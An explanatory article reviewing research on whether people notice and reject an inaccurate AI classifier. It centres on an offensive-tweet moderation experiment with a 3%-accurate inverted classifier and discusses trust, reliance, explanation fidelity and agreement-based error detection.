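# Do people notice and reject an AI classifier that is consistently wrong?

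## What does it mean to detect and refuse a bad classifier?

A classifier is a computer system that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort skin lesions into cancerous and harmless, or hotel reviews into genuine and fake. In many serious uses, a person such as a dermatologist or a moderator sees the classifier's label and then decides what to do. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Human review protects people only if the reviewer can tell when the classifier is wrong and acts on it. Automation researchers have long studied whether reviewers do this, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as noticing an error and what counts as acting on it.

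### A tool that flags offensive posts

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) describes an experiment about a hypothetical company that sells to teenagers and has to keep its social media pages clean. A moderator reads the posts, and a classifier labels each one "offensive" or "not offensive". One of the classifiers in the experiment labelled only 3% of posts correctly.

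That percentage is the tool's accuracy, the share of cases it labels correctly. A label counted as correct if it matched the one human annotators had given, and the researchers kept only posts on which every annotator (at least three for each post) had agreed. Half of the posts were offensive, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, and an accuracy of 3% is much worse than that.

An explanation is information given with an output to show why the system produced it. It might be a set of similar past cases or a few sentences of plain English. In the running example, the tool colours four of the fourteen or fifteen words in a post, and the moderator is supposed to read the coloured words as the ones that determined the label.

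Fidelity, which many researchers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Papenmeier and colleagues tested the fidelity of explanations that coloured certain words in a post. They deleted all the other words and ran the classifier again. When an algorithm had picked the words by their influence on the model, the classifier gave the same label as before for 97% to 100% of posts. When the researchers picked four words at random, it gave the same label for 72% to 77%. Even arbitrary highlighting often preserves the label, because there are only two labels and more than a quarter of the post remains, so fidelity is a matter of degree.

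Plausibility, unlike fidelity, is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Suppose the tool labels "you absolute idiot" as offensive and highlights "idiot". Any moderator would find this explanation convincing, but it has no fidelity if the model reacted to something else, such as the name of the account. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a model relies on "the" and "at", an explanation that shows this will look like nonsense.

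Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use a thought experiment to distinguish an explanation's usefulness from its fidelity. A system highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation signals an error. Yet none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its output. So neither better user performance nor a user's opinion that an explanation makes sense is evidence of fidelity. Tests that don't rely on human judgement also have problems. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rest on different assumptions, their results vary across tasks and models, and how to validate them remains an open problem.

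### Wrong on everything, wrong at random, wrong on slang

"Bad classifier" can mean several things, and the moderator's job differs with each.

The simplest case is a tool that misclassifies 97 of every 100 posts. A moderator who can read the posts will almost certainly encounter an error immediately and another soon after.

Now take a tool with 80% accuracy, which makes 20 errors in 100 posts. Perhaps the errors fall at random, so that nothing about a post predicts whether its label is wrong. The moderator can learn that the tool is mediocre, but there is no pattern for her to find. Or perhaps all 20 errors fall on posts in teenage slang: the tool mislabels every one of those and gets the other 80 right. This is systematic error, error that recurs whenever a certain kind of case appears. (The tool that fails on nearly everything also errs systematically; its "kind of case" just happens to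 be almost all of them.)

The tool is 80% accurate whether its errors are all on slang posts or scattered. If they are all on slang, a moderator who notices the pattern can reverse the tool's labels on those posts, follow it on the rest, and get all 100 labels right. No such rule exists for scattered errors. But she has to see slang posts to find the pattern. If one post in twenty contains slang, a moderator who tries the tool on 15 posts has a 46% chance of seeing none, in which case she will think the tool is perfect.

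### Noticing, stopping and diagnosing

Studies often report that people "detected" or "rejected" a bad system. Those words can mean that people noticed the system was bad, stopped following it, or said what was wrong with it. People can do one of these without the others.

Gaube and colleagues separate monitoring from intervening in their framework for human oversight. Monitoring succeeds when cues to a problem are available and the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. Intervening has other requirements, including authority, skill, and an action that is feasible at that moment.

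Failures to notice can last a long time. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and ran aground before the crew intervened. The moderator, by contrast, knows that the tool is poor but fails to stop using it, because her employer counts posts per hour and accepting a label takes one click.

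People can also refuse a bad classifier without noticing that it is bad. A moderator who ignores all software on principle will refuse every classifier's labels, whether they are right or wrong, so her refusal doesn't show whether she can detect a bad one.

Diagnosis is the most demanding of the three. A moderator can protect her own posts without it, but she can't say where the tool remains safe to use or tell the developers what to repair. Gaube and colleagues place that second task in a different layer of oversight. A radiologist corrects one report, while someone else looks at the pattern across many reports and retrains or suspends the system. For that person, "It mislabels slang" is much more useful than "I don't trust it."

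### Trust, reliance, calibration, resolution

Researchers usually measure whether people notice a bad classifier by asking them, and whether they stop relying on it by watching what they do. Self-reported trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a questionnaire; Papenmeier and colleagues averaged 19 items into a single score. Reliance is what people do with the system's advice, measured by how often or how far they follow it. Later researchers still use Lee and See's formulation, in which trust is an attitude that guides reliance, a behaviour, but does not fully determine it. For example, operators may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but have no alternative.

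Most experimenters now observe reliance by asking participants for two decisions. Participants judge a case alone, then decide again after seeing the machine's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting or following incorrect recommendations. Underreliance is rejecting correct ones. Raees and Papangelis show that research groups count the same events differently, and this difference matters when a classifier is very bad.

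Suppose the moderator labels 90% of posts correctly on her own and never looks at the tool, which is wrong on 97 posts in 100. She mislabels about ten of those 97, and because there are only two labels, her wrong answers match the tool's. The older measure compares only her final answer with the wrong advice, so it records about 10% overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which counts overreliance only when she starts with the right answer and abandons it after seeing the advice. Her overreliance is then zero, which is more accurate because she never looked at the tool.

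Calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on a system and how good the system is. It is bad when people heavily trust a poor tool or heavily distrust a good one. Resolution is the ability to tell a system's right outputs from its wrong ones, case by case. Lee and See use "resolution" in a coarser sense, to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They use a separate term, functional specificity, for trust that attaches to particular parts of a system, as when a moderator trusts the tool on everything except slang.

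A person can be calibrated but have no resolution. If the moderator uses the tool with 80% accuracy, accepts 80 of its 100 labels at random, and reverses the rest, her overall rate of reliance matches the tool's accuracy. But on average she accepts 64 right labels and 16 wrong ones, and only 4 of the 20 labels she reverses were wrong. She ends with 68 correctly labeled posts, compared with 80 if she had accepted every label.

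### Hit rates and false alarms

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise, to measure separately how people respond to correct and wrong advice. The hit rate is how often a person follows correct advice, and the false alarm rate is how often she follows wrong advice. Both rates include only cases where the advice contradicts her first judgement, on the assumption that nobody changes her mind when the machine agrees with her.

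If a moderator working alone is right on 90% of 1,000 posts, a tool is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, the two will agree on 740 posts, with both right on 720 and both wrong on 20. They will disagree on the other 260, where the tool will be right on 80 and wrong on 180.

| Moderator | Correct advice followed (hit rate) | Wrong advice followed (false alarm rate) | Correct final labels out of 1,000 |
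|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 of 180 (0%) | 900 |
| Discriminates well | 72 of 80 (90%) | 0 of 180 (0%) | 972 |
| Follows everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 180 of 180 (100%) | 800 |

A moderator who rejects every label and one who can recognise bad labels have the same false alarm rate, so a researcher who looked only at responses to wrong labels could not tell them apart. The researcher also needs the hit rate, which measures how often each moderator accepts correct labels.

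If the tool is only 3% accurate, the moderator and the tool disagree on 876 posts, and the tool is right on three of them. A moderator who always rejects the tool's label still gets 900 posts right, and one who could tell perfectly when to accept it would get 903. In a session of 15 posts, fewer than one moderator in twenty would see a case where the tool was right and she was wrong. An experiment with this tool therefore makes refusal easiest to observe, but makes resolution nearly impossible to observe.

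The theory boils the two rates down to two quantities. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve (so that z of 50% is 0). Then:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the person follows right and wrong advice at the same rate. A positive c means she tends to reject advice whether it is right or wrong, and a negative c means she tends to accept it.

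Berger and colleagues applied this scheme to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as identifying skin cancer and fake hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted people, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong, but also 66% of the time if it was right. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. Someone who followed 90% of correct advice and 10% of wrong advice would have a d′ of 2.6. Most of the refusal in these data came from a general reluctance to change an answer, and a little came from telling wrong advice from right.

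*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses the same theory but treats the error as the signal. In that paper, a hit means catching a mistake, whereas for Berger and colleagues it means accepting good advice.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Research on advice from machines started from two opposing expectations. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine, even against contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015, is the tendency to stop using a machine after seeing it err, even when it is still more accurate than a human.

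*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) argues that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but that a person without the bias need not be averse and may just use the machine well. A tool that is wrong on 97 posts in 100 can reveal automation bias, where people follow bad advice, but almost never aversion, where they reject good advice, because it gives them hardly any good advice to reject.

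## What happened when people used a classifier that was wrong 97% of the time?

The tool that flags offensive posts comes from an online experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues. They recruited 327 people and analysed the answers of 286, after dropping those who quit early or failed an attention check. Papenmeier (2019), *Trust in automated decision making*, the master's thesis behind the paper, reports much more of the data, including the size of each group and raw counts of the labels people changed. Those counts let readers check some of the paper's conclusions. The thesis's group sizes add up to 287 rather than 286, and a few of its rates differ slightly from the paper's.

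### Two rounds with the same fifteen tweets

Participants imagined running the social media accounts of a youth TV channel with strict rules against hateful, pornographic and vulgar language. They first labelled 15 tweets by hand as offensive or not offensive. They then read about an automatic detection system and labelled 15 tweets described as "very similar", which were actually the same tweets in a new order with the system's label beside each one. Papenmeier chose the words "very similar" so that people wouldn't feel bound to repeat their first answers. Finally, they filled in the trust questionnaire and rated how well they understood the system.

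Each participant saw only one of nine versions of the system, which combined an accuracy of 97%, 76% or 3% with faithful highlighting, random highlighting or none. Participants therefore could not compare the bad classifier with a good one.

To get a classifier that fails this badly, the researchers had to train it to fail. The 97% version was a small neural network trained on labelled tweets. For the 3% version they trained the same network again with every training label swapped, so it learned to call insults harmless and harmless posts offensive. It learned the swapped task as well as the first network had learned the real one, and it always gave the opposite label. (This means it held as much information as the good one, for anyone who realised that it was inverted.)

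The middle version was a logistic regression, a model that gives each word a weight for or against "offensive" and adds up the weights. It was too accurate at first, so the researchers replaced every weight with +1 or −1. The model then only counted the words for and against, and its accuracy dropped to 76%.

To choose faithful highlights for the two neural networks, the researchers used L2X, an algorithm that learns which words carry the most information about a model's output. For the middle classifier, they picked words that had counted towards its label. In the fidelity check, even one faithfully chosen word reproduced the original label for at least 97% of tweets, while one random word did so for 58% to 64%, not far above a coin flip. Results with four random words varied a lot between the study's ten sets of tweets. In one set, four random words reproduced the best classifier's label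 93% of the time, so some people in the "random" groups saw highlighting that was close to faithful.

### Low trust, with or without highlighting

The table gives the group sizes and trust scores from the thesis. The last column is the paper's behavioural measure, the share of tweets on which a participant switched to the system's answer, counting only tweets that the participant first labelled correctly and the system labelled wrongly.

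| Accuracy | Highlighting | People | Mean trust (standard deviation) | Switched to the system's wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 30 | 2.68 (0.40) | 0.36 |
| 97% | Random | 32 | 2.68 (0.48) | 0.17 |
| 97% | None | 34 | 3.00 (0.51) | 0.06 |
| 76% | Faithful | 33 | 2.63 (0.48) | 0.12 |
| 76% | Random | 30 | 2.21 (0.51) | 0.13 |
| 76% | None | 30 | 2.63 (0.46) | 0.11 |
| 3% | Faithful | 38 | 1.92 (0.43) | 0.07 |
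| 3% | Random | 30 | 1.95 (0.40) | 0.07 |
| 3% | None | 30 | 2.02 (0.55) | 0.09 |

Accuracy affected trust more than highlighting did. Without highlighting, trust on a five-point scale was 3.0 for the best classifier, 2.6 for the middle one and 2.0 for the bad one. Highlighting did not raise trust in any classifier. Both kinds of highlighting lowered it by about 0.3 points for the best classifier, and random highlighting lowered it by 0.4 for the middle one. For the bad classifier, trust and rates of switching were nearly the same with either kind of highlighting or none. Papenmeier and colleagues concluded that a bad classifier does not fool users, whatever explanation comes with it.

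Seven of the 19 questions were about the system's developers, the participant's experience with similar systems, or automated systems in general. A person who thought this tool was useless could still give those seven middling answers, so the average score understates how badly people thought of it. The scoring formula in the thesis also subtracts negatively worded items from 5, but a five-point scale needs 6. If answers ran from 1 to 5, someone who ticked the middle box throughout would score about 2.7, not 3. The best classifier's 2.7 to 3.0 would then be neutral to slightly positive, which is less odd than mild distrust of a nearly perfect tool. Comparisons between groups still hold, because every group was scored with the same formula.

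Participants also rated the bad classifier as hard to predict, scoring it between 1.9 and 2.1 on predictability, against 2.9 to 3.2 for the best one. Anyone who had spotted the inversion could have predicted almost every label, so people noticed that the tool was bad, but few seem to have realized that its labels were inverted. Some may have read "unpredictable" as "wrong", though. Faithful highlighting didn't help them. On three questions about how well they understood the system, users of the bad classifier averaged 2.5 with either kind of highlighting and 2.9 without. One passage in the thesis's discussion reports the opposite, but the table of means is clear, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

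### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

With 30 to 38 people in each group, three similar averages could hide a real difference. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives a confidence interval, but the figures in the table are enough to work one out. This is a new calculation, not Papenmeier's. For the bad classifier, comparing faithful highlighting with none:

- difference in mean trust: 1.917 − 2.018 = −0.10
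- standard error: √(0.428²/38 + 0.546²/30) = 0.12
- 95% interval: −0.34 to +0.14

The same sum for random highlighting against none gives −0.32 to +0.18.

Faithful highlighting could have raised people's trust in the bad classifier by at most about 0.14 points. The middle classifier scored 0.61 points higher than the bad one when neither had highlighting, so faithful highlighting closed less than a quarter of that gap. Random highlighting closed at most 30% of it. Correcting for the three comparisons among the three groups raises the limits to 0.20 points for faithful highlighting and 0.24 for random highlighting. If highlighting affected only the 12 questions about the tool itself, the limit of 0.14 on the whole questionnaire corresponds to a limit of about 0.22 on those questions.

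The data are much weaker on whether highlighting made people trust the bad classifier *less*. They are consistent with a drop of a third of a point, which is about how much highlighting lowered trust in the best classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues divided the usual 5% significance threshold by nine to allow for many comparisons. At that threshold, groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 points and a roughly even chance of detecting one of 0.3.

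There is good evidence that people still distrusted the bad classifier despite these explanations, but little evidence that the explanations had no effect on trust. The claim of "the same trust whatever the explanation" is therefore too strong.

It seems more likely that users of the bad classifier saw the highlighting but had already made up their minds than that they barely looked at it. Random highlighting lowered trust in the middle classifier, so at least some people in that group were looking. Still, some people may have paid little attention. Most of Papenmeier's participants earned £1.40 for an estimated 12 minutes, which covered 30 tweets and almost as many questions, so they had reason to hurry. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes another online study in which many participants spent little time on the explanations.

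Neither kind of highlighting was meant to persuade. The tool showed "not offensive" in green and coloured the highlighted words to match, so a faithful explanation of the bad classifier would often have shown an insult in green as the reason for calling a post harmless, which was unlikely to persuade anyone. Papenmeier and colleagues left it to later research whether people accept explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues studied such explanations, which they call bogus. Their participants judged whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser, and fewer of those who got bogus explanations followed the AI. But that task had little in common with checking a tool that is visibly wrong on nearly every case, so neither experiment tested a persuasive explanation of a terrible classifier.

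### Some people followed it anyway

Papenmeier and colleagues based their "not fooled" conclusion partly on the similarly low rates at which the three groups with the bad classifier switched to its wrong labels. But similar rates show only that the highlighting made little difference, since all three groups could have been slightly fooled to the same degree.

Some people seem to have been swayed by the bad classifier. Of the 98 people who used it, 48 changed at least one correct label to its wrong one. Some of these changes must be noise, because people who label a tweet twice don't always give the same answer. It is unclear how many, because the experiment had no group that relabelled the tweets without a classifier.

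The raw counts in the thesis are a partial substitute. The best and the bad classifier gave opposite labels, and participants' tweets came from the same ten sets, so the counts show how people responded to broadly the same tweets under each label. The next table combines the three highlighting groups for each classifier and leaves out the few tweets that the best classifier got wrong. The totals are the thesis's counts divided by its rates. Papenmeier did not make this comparison.

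| Participant's first label | With the 97% classifier | With the 3% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right | System showed the same label; people changed 25 of 1,079 (2.3%) | System showed the opposite label; people changed 81 of 1,116 (7.3%) |
| Wrong | System showed the opposite label; people changed 85 of 307 (27.7%) | System showed the same label; people changed 21 of 289 (7.3%) |

People abandoned a correct label about three times as often when the bad classifier contradicted it as when the best classifier confirmed it, a difference of five percentage points. Part of that difference may be because the best classifier's confirmation encouraged people to keep their answers. The bad classifier's wrong labels therefore probably increased how often people abandoned correct labels by between zero and five points.

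Counting every tweet, people using the bad classifier changed 82 labels from right to wrong between the two rounds and only 25 from wrong to right. These numbers should have been about equal if the classifier had no influence and people neither improved with practice nor got tired. The share of labels that matched the annotators' fell from 79% to 75% with the bad classifier, but rose from 78% to 81% with the best one. Tiredness could produce a fall and practice a rise, but neither would produce a fall in one group and a rise in the other.

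The imbalance is hard to put down to chance or a few careless people, since at least 48 people made a change in the harmful direction and at most 25 made one in the helpful direction. Still, participants mostly rejected the classifier's suggestions, and seeing them made their results only a little worse. They had an average of 11 correct labels that the classifier contradicted, and on average they gave up fewer than one of them.

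Highlighting didn't lead people to give up more correct labels. People with faithful highlighting gave up 27 correct labels out of about 445, and people without any highlighting gave up 31 out of 337. Similarly, *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* found that explanations had no significant effect on people's accuracy or how often they agreed with the model in a very similar task.

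The counts also show that the bad classifier seemed more accurate to participants than its actual 3%, because they disagreed with the annotators on about a fifth of the tweets. Its label matched a participant's own first label 23% of the time, or on three or four tweets out of 15, compared with 76% for the best classifier. Participants had only their own opinion to judge the tool by, and the bad classifier disagreed with them often enough that they still distrusted it.

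### Four people against one

People said they trusted the best classifier most when it had no highlighting, yet they followed its errors most often when it had faithful highlighting (0.36 against 0.06). Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people follow an explained label without thinking, and become critical only when a questionnaire makes them reflect. They borrow the idea from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more willing to grant a small request if it came with a reason, even one that explained nothing.

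The idea is interesting but rests on very few observations. The best classifier made so few mistakes that 42 of its 96 users never saw one, and the other 54 saw one each. Among people who saw an error, 4 of 14 followed it with faithful highlighting, compared with 1 of 23 without highlighting. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for that difference, before correcting for multiple comparisons. Papenmeier warns in the thesis that the sample is small, and the paper calls the behavioural results ambiguous.

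There are more data for the opposite case, in which the best classifier was right and the participant had been wrong. If faithful highlighting made people follow the system without thinking, they should have followed it more often there too. In the thesis's counts, they switched to the right label on 32 of 105 tweets with faithful highlighting and 31 of 98 with none, about the same rate. (The paper's own rates are 0.32 and 0.26, a small gap in the expected direction.) So at 97% accuracy, this experiment is weak evidence that how much people trust a classifier can differ from how much they rely on it. The bad classifier is a better example, because people distrusted it and still occasionally followed it.

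### An easy test to pass

Every participant had labelled the same tweets a few minutes before seeing the system's labels. They needed only to remember their answer, or reread 14 or 15 words, to see that the system was wrong. Few moderators judge a post before they see the tool's label. Companies buy such tools so that their staff don't have to judge every post themselves, and a moderator who sees the label first may never form her own opinion.

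*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual two-step procedure, in which people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, with one that shows the suggestion at once. Papenmeier also used the two-step procedure. If deciding first protects people, those conditions favoured rejecting a bad classifier, and people may reject one less often when they see its suggestion at once.

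People who distrust a very inaccurate classifier may still miss its individual errors. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, participants rated explanations of hate speech classifications. Their trust when the classification was wrong was 96% to 98% of their trust when it was right. This is compatible with the low trust among Papenmeier's participants, who rated a whole system once, after watching it fail about a dozen times. A person who rates a single explanation may not notice that the label is wrong.

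The experiment also gave people no way to switch the tool off, ask for another one or report a fault. The closest they could come to refusing it was to give the same answer as before, which took no extra effort because each answer took one click whether or not it matched the system's label. The experiment doesn't show whether the same people would have stopped using the tool at work or complained to the manager who had given it to them. It also doesn't show how quickly they lost faith in the tool, because they filled in the trust questionnaire only once, after the fifteenth tweet.

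Random assignment also distributed the sets of tweets unevenly. Of the 30 people who used the bad classifier without highlighting, nine saw the same set, and one of the other nine sets went to no one. Some sets were probably harder than others, so small differences between the groups, like the 0.07 and 0.09 in the first table, shouldn't carry much weight.

*It's Complicated* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022), published in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, examined trust, accuracy and explanations again. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), a conceptual paper, cites it for the point that people can form different views of the same system. The intervals and counts above come only from the 2019 data, and this section does not establish whether the result for the bad classifier held in the 2022 study.

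## How do people notice errors when nobody tells them the right answer?

Papenmeier's participants never learned how the annotators had labelled the tweets, and moderators rarely have such labels to check against either. But a moderator can judge a post herself and compare her judgment with the tool's label. If the two keep differing, she will begin to suspect the tool, though how reliable her suspicion is depends on how good her own judgment is.

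### What disagreement can reveal

Suppose a classifier is right with probability a and its user is right with probability q. There are two labels, and their errors are independent, so a post that misleads one of them is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability aq. They also agree when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − q), because with two labels there is only one wrong answer to give. Adding these and rearranging:

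P(agree) = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(q − ½)

How far the agreement rate is from 50% therefore depends on how far the classifier's accuracy is from chance, multiplied by how far the user's is. If either is only guessing, they agree half the time, regardless of the other's accuracy.

The table applies the formula to 15 cases and the three accuracies in Papenmeier's experiment.

| User's own accuracy | Agreements with the 97% classifier | With the 76% classifier | With the 3% classifier |
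|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.1 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| 79% | 11.6 | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 8.9 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The 79% row matches Papenmeier's participants working alone. For them, the formula predicts 77% agreement with the best classifier and 23% with the bad one. Both predictions are within about a point of the actual rates, so the assumption of independent errors is about right for those tweets.

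A user who is right 90% of the time agrees with the bad classifier, which is 3% accurate, on about two posts out of 15, and will almost certainly notice that something is wrong. A user who is right 60% of the time agrees with it on about six, compared with nine for the best classifier. Chance can easily hide a difference that small, and this user has a 23% chance of agreeing with the bad classifier on eight or more of the 15 posts. A user who is right 50% of the time cannot use agreement to tell the three classifiers apart, even after thousands of posts.

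Whether a classifier is obviously bad therefore depends on the user as well as the system. The 3% classifier was obviously bad to people who can recognise an insult. A classifier that mislabelled 97% of skin lesions would be just as obviously bad to a good dermatologist, but a patient who can't tell a cancerous mole from a harmless one would agree with it as often as with an excellent one.

The patient may also notice that the classifier gives one label too often. If 2 moles in 100 are cancerous and the classifier is wrong about 97% of each kind, it will call about 95 of the 100 cancerous, which should worry anyone who knows that the disease is rare. Papenmeier's tweets were evenly split, so an inverted classifier still produced a normal-looking mix of labels. Having more categories also helps a weak user notice errors. If posts are sorted into ten topics and wrong answers are spread evenly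 over the nine wrong topics, a user who is right 60% of the time will agree with a classifier that is right 97% of the time on about nine posts in 15, and with one that is right 3% of the time on about one in 15.

Telling a good classifier from a mediocre one is much harder than spotting a terrible one. A user who is right 90% of the time needs about 60 cases to tell 97% accuracy from 76% with a 5% chance of error either way, while a user who is right 60% of the time needs about 1,500. Both figures are too low for real users, because they apply to someone who keeps count and knows how often each classifier should agree with her, which requires knowing her own accuracy.

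### Do people go by agreement?

Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they have little or no information about its performance. They found that people's reliance depended significantly on how often the model agreed with them on tasks they felt confident about.

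Concentrating on those tasks makes sense. A user might be right 95% of the time on five easy posts and guess on ten hard ones. On the easy posts, she will agree with a 97% accurate classifier 4.6 times on average and with a 3% accurate one 0.4 times. On the hard posts, she will agree with either classifier about five times. Since the hard posts add only noise, she does better to ignore them. This works only if her confidence is a good guide to her accuracy.

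*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) tested agreement as a cue more directly. Across nine experiments, 360 people first worked with two computer-generated advisers and then chose which one to hear from on each question. In one task they judged which of two boxes held more dots, and the software adjusted the difficulty so that they were right about 71% of the time. In the other they judged whether a historical event came before or after a given date, and were right 59% of the time.

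Participants who got no feedback chose an 80% accurate adviser over a 60% accurate one 57% of the time in the dots task, a small but reliable preference. In the dates task, they showed no preference between advisers who were 80% and 59% accurate. The formula may explain why the results differed. In the dots task, the better adviser agreed with people on 63% of trials and the worse one on 54%, a difference of about five agreements over the 60 practice trials with each. In the dates task, the rates were 55% and 52%, and people had only 15 practice trials with each adviser, so the expected difference was about half an agreement. Other participants, who learned after each practice question whether their final answer was correct, chose the better adviser 67% of the time.

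People also preferred agreement when it was unrelated to accuracy. In another version of the dots task, both advisers were right 71% of the time, but the software made one agree with the participant on 77% of trials and the other on 52%. People chose the adviser that agreed more often 61% of the time. The formula's assumption of independence fails here because that adviser's answers depended on the participant's own. If a classifier learned from labels written by people who misread the same posts as the moderator, it will agree with her mistakes and seem more accurate than it is, even if it wasn't designed to agree with her.

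Jaquiery and Yeung had people choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one. Without feedback, people chose the accurate adviser on average 54% of the time in the dots task and 49% in the dates task, and neither figure differs reliably from an even split. Individuals ranged from always choosing one adviser to always choosing the other. Jaquiery and Yeung had expected people to prefer the agreeable adviser, as they would if they judged only by agreement. With feedback, people chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

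Jaquiery and Yeung offer several explanations, including that agreement may look suspicious on a question the person found very hard. They also found no significant correlation between how often an adviser had agreed with a particular participant and how often that participant chose the adviser, though the design kept the variation in agreement small. The experiments are reasonable evidence that people use agreement as a cue when they have no feedback, but poor evidence that it is the only cue they use.

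### Being given a score

In older research on automation, *Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues) reports that users of a simulated quality-monitoring system perceived its accuracy correctly and adjusted their trust to match. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) describes a related experiment in which a system's failures affected trust more strongly than its successes. Users in the 2017 experiment weren't given an accuracy figure, but *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) points out that they did receive feedback after interacting with the system. The 2017 experiment therefore doesn't show that people can sense a system's accuracy without help.

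Yin and colleagues studied the difference between what people hear about a model and what they later learn about it. Participants read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, the instructions gave the model's accuracy on earlier data as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave no figure. All groups saw identical predictions. After 20 of the 40 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

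Before that screen, the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, compared with a little over 1% afterwards. In a later experiment with 1,042 people, the screen showed a model score of 55%, 80% or 100%, and everyone then saw the same predictions for the remaining 20 dates. People switched more often after a higher score, whether the instructions had stated 50% or 90% accuracy. A low score also weakened the effect of the stated accuracy. When the screen showed 55%, people who had first read 60% no longer differed detectably from those who had read 90%, although people who had read 50% still did.

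The paper calls the score on the screen "observed accuracy", which could mislead a reader interested in unaided detection, because participants read the score rather than working it out by watching the model. The researchers did not test whether anyone had sensed the model's accuracy before seeing the score.

Participants in a follow-up could hardly have judged the model's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 people the same speed-dating task and added a confidence score to each of the model's predictions. On the first 20 dates, the model was right either 55% or 95% of the time, but participants were right only 53.6% of the time. If their errors were independent of the model's, they would have agreed with the 55% model on about 10.1 of the 20 dates and with the 95% model on about 10.6.

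People who read on the screen that the model had been 95% accurate switched to its later predictions more often than people who read 55%, and said they trusted it more. Both differences were about three quarters of a standard deviation. The accuracy stated in the instructions had a much smaller effect on switching and trust, and the model's confidence scores had no clear effect on either. People can therefore respond well to a model's accuracy without being able to detect it, and a study that tells them the accuracy tests only how they respond to it.

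The experiments used small classifiers, now outdated, that turned a table of ratings into a yes or a no. The findings about people are probably less dated, because participants saw only a yes or no and some percentages, which a much stronger system could also have shown them.

### As errors accumulate

If the moderator judged the tool only by how often it agreed with her, and reasoned perfectly, each disagreement would multiply her odds that the tool is bad by a fixed factor. Suppose she starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the tool is 97% accurate rather than 3% accurate. If she is right about 90% of posts, a disagreement is seven times as likely with the bad tool as with the good one, so three disagreements in a row are enough for her to conclude that the tool is probably bad. If she is right about 60% of posts, a disagreement is only 1.5 times as likely with the bad tool, and she needs 13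 more disagreements than agreements to change her mind. With the bad tool, that takes about 70 posts on average.

Real users don't calculate like this. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) For each of 160 faces, they gave a probability, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise the probability. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs. Participants were never told the right answers, and the AI was right about 76% of the time.

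When the AI contradicted a firm belief, people on average moved a long way towards the AI's answer. Among those who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% after they saw the AI classify the person as over 21. People whose estimates were only slightly on the other side of 50% from the AI's answer moved by about 8 points. So a flat contradiction makes people doubt themselves as well as the AI, and a single contradiction doesn't show them which is wrong.

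Kovach and colleagues also looked at what people did after holding firm against the AI. They picked out 3,122 occasions on which the AI contradicted a firm belief, the participant moved by 5 points or less, and the same participant had revised at least one earlier answer. These participants presumably thought the AI had just made an obvious mistake. On the next face, they revised their belief in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise.

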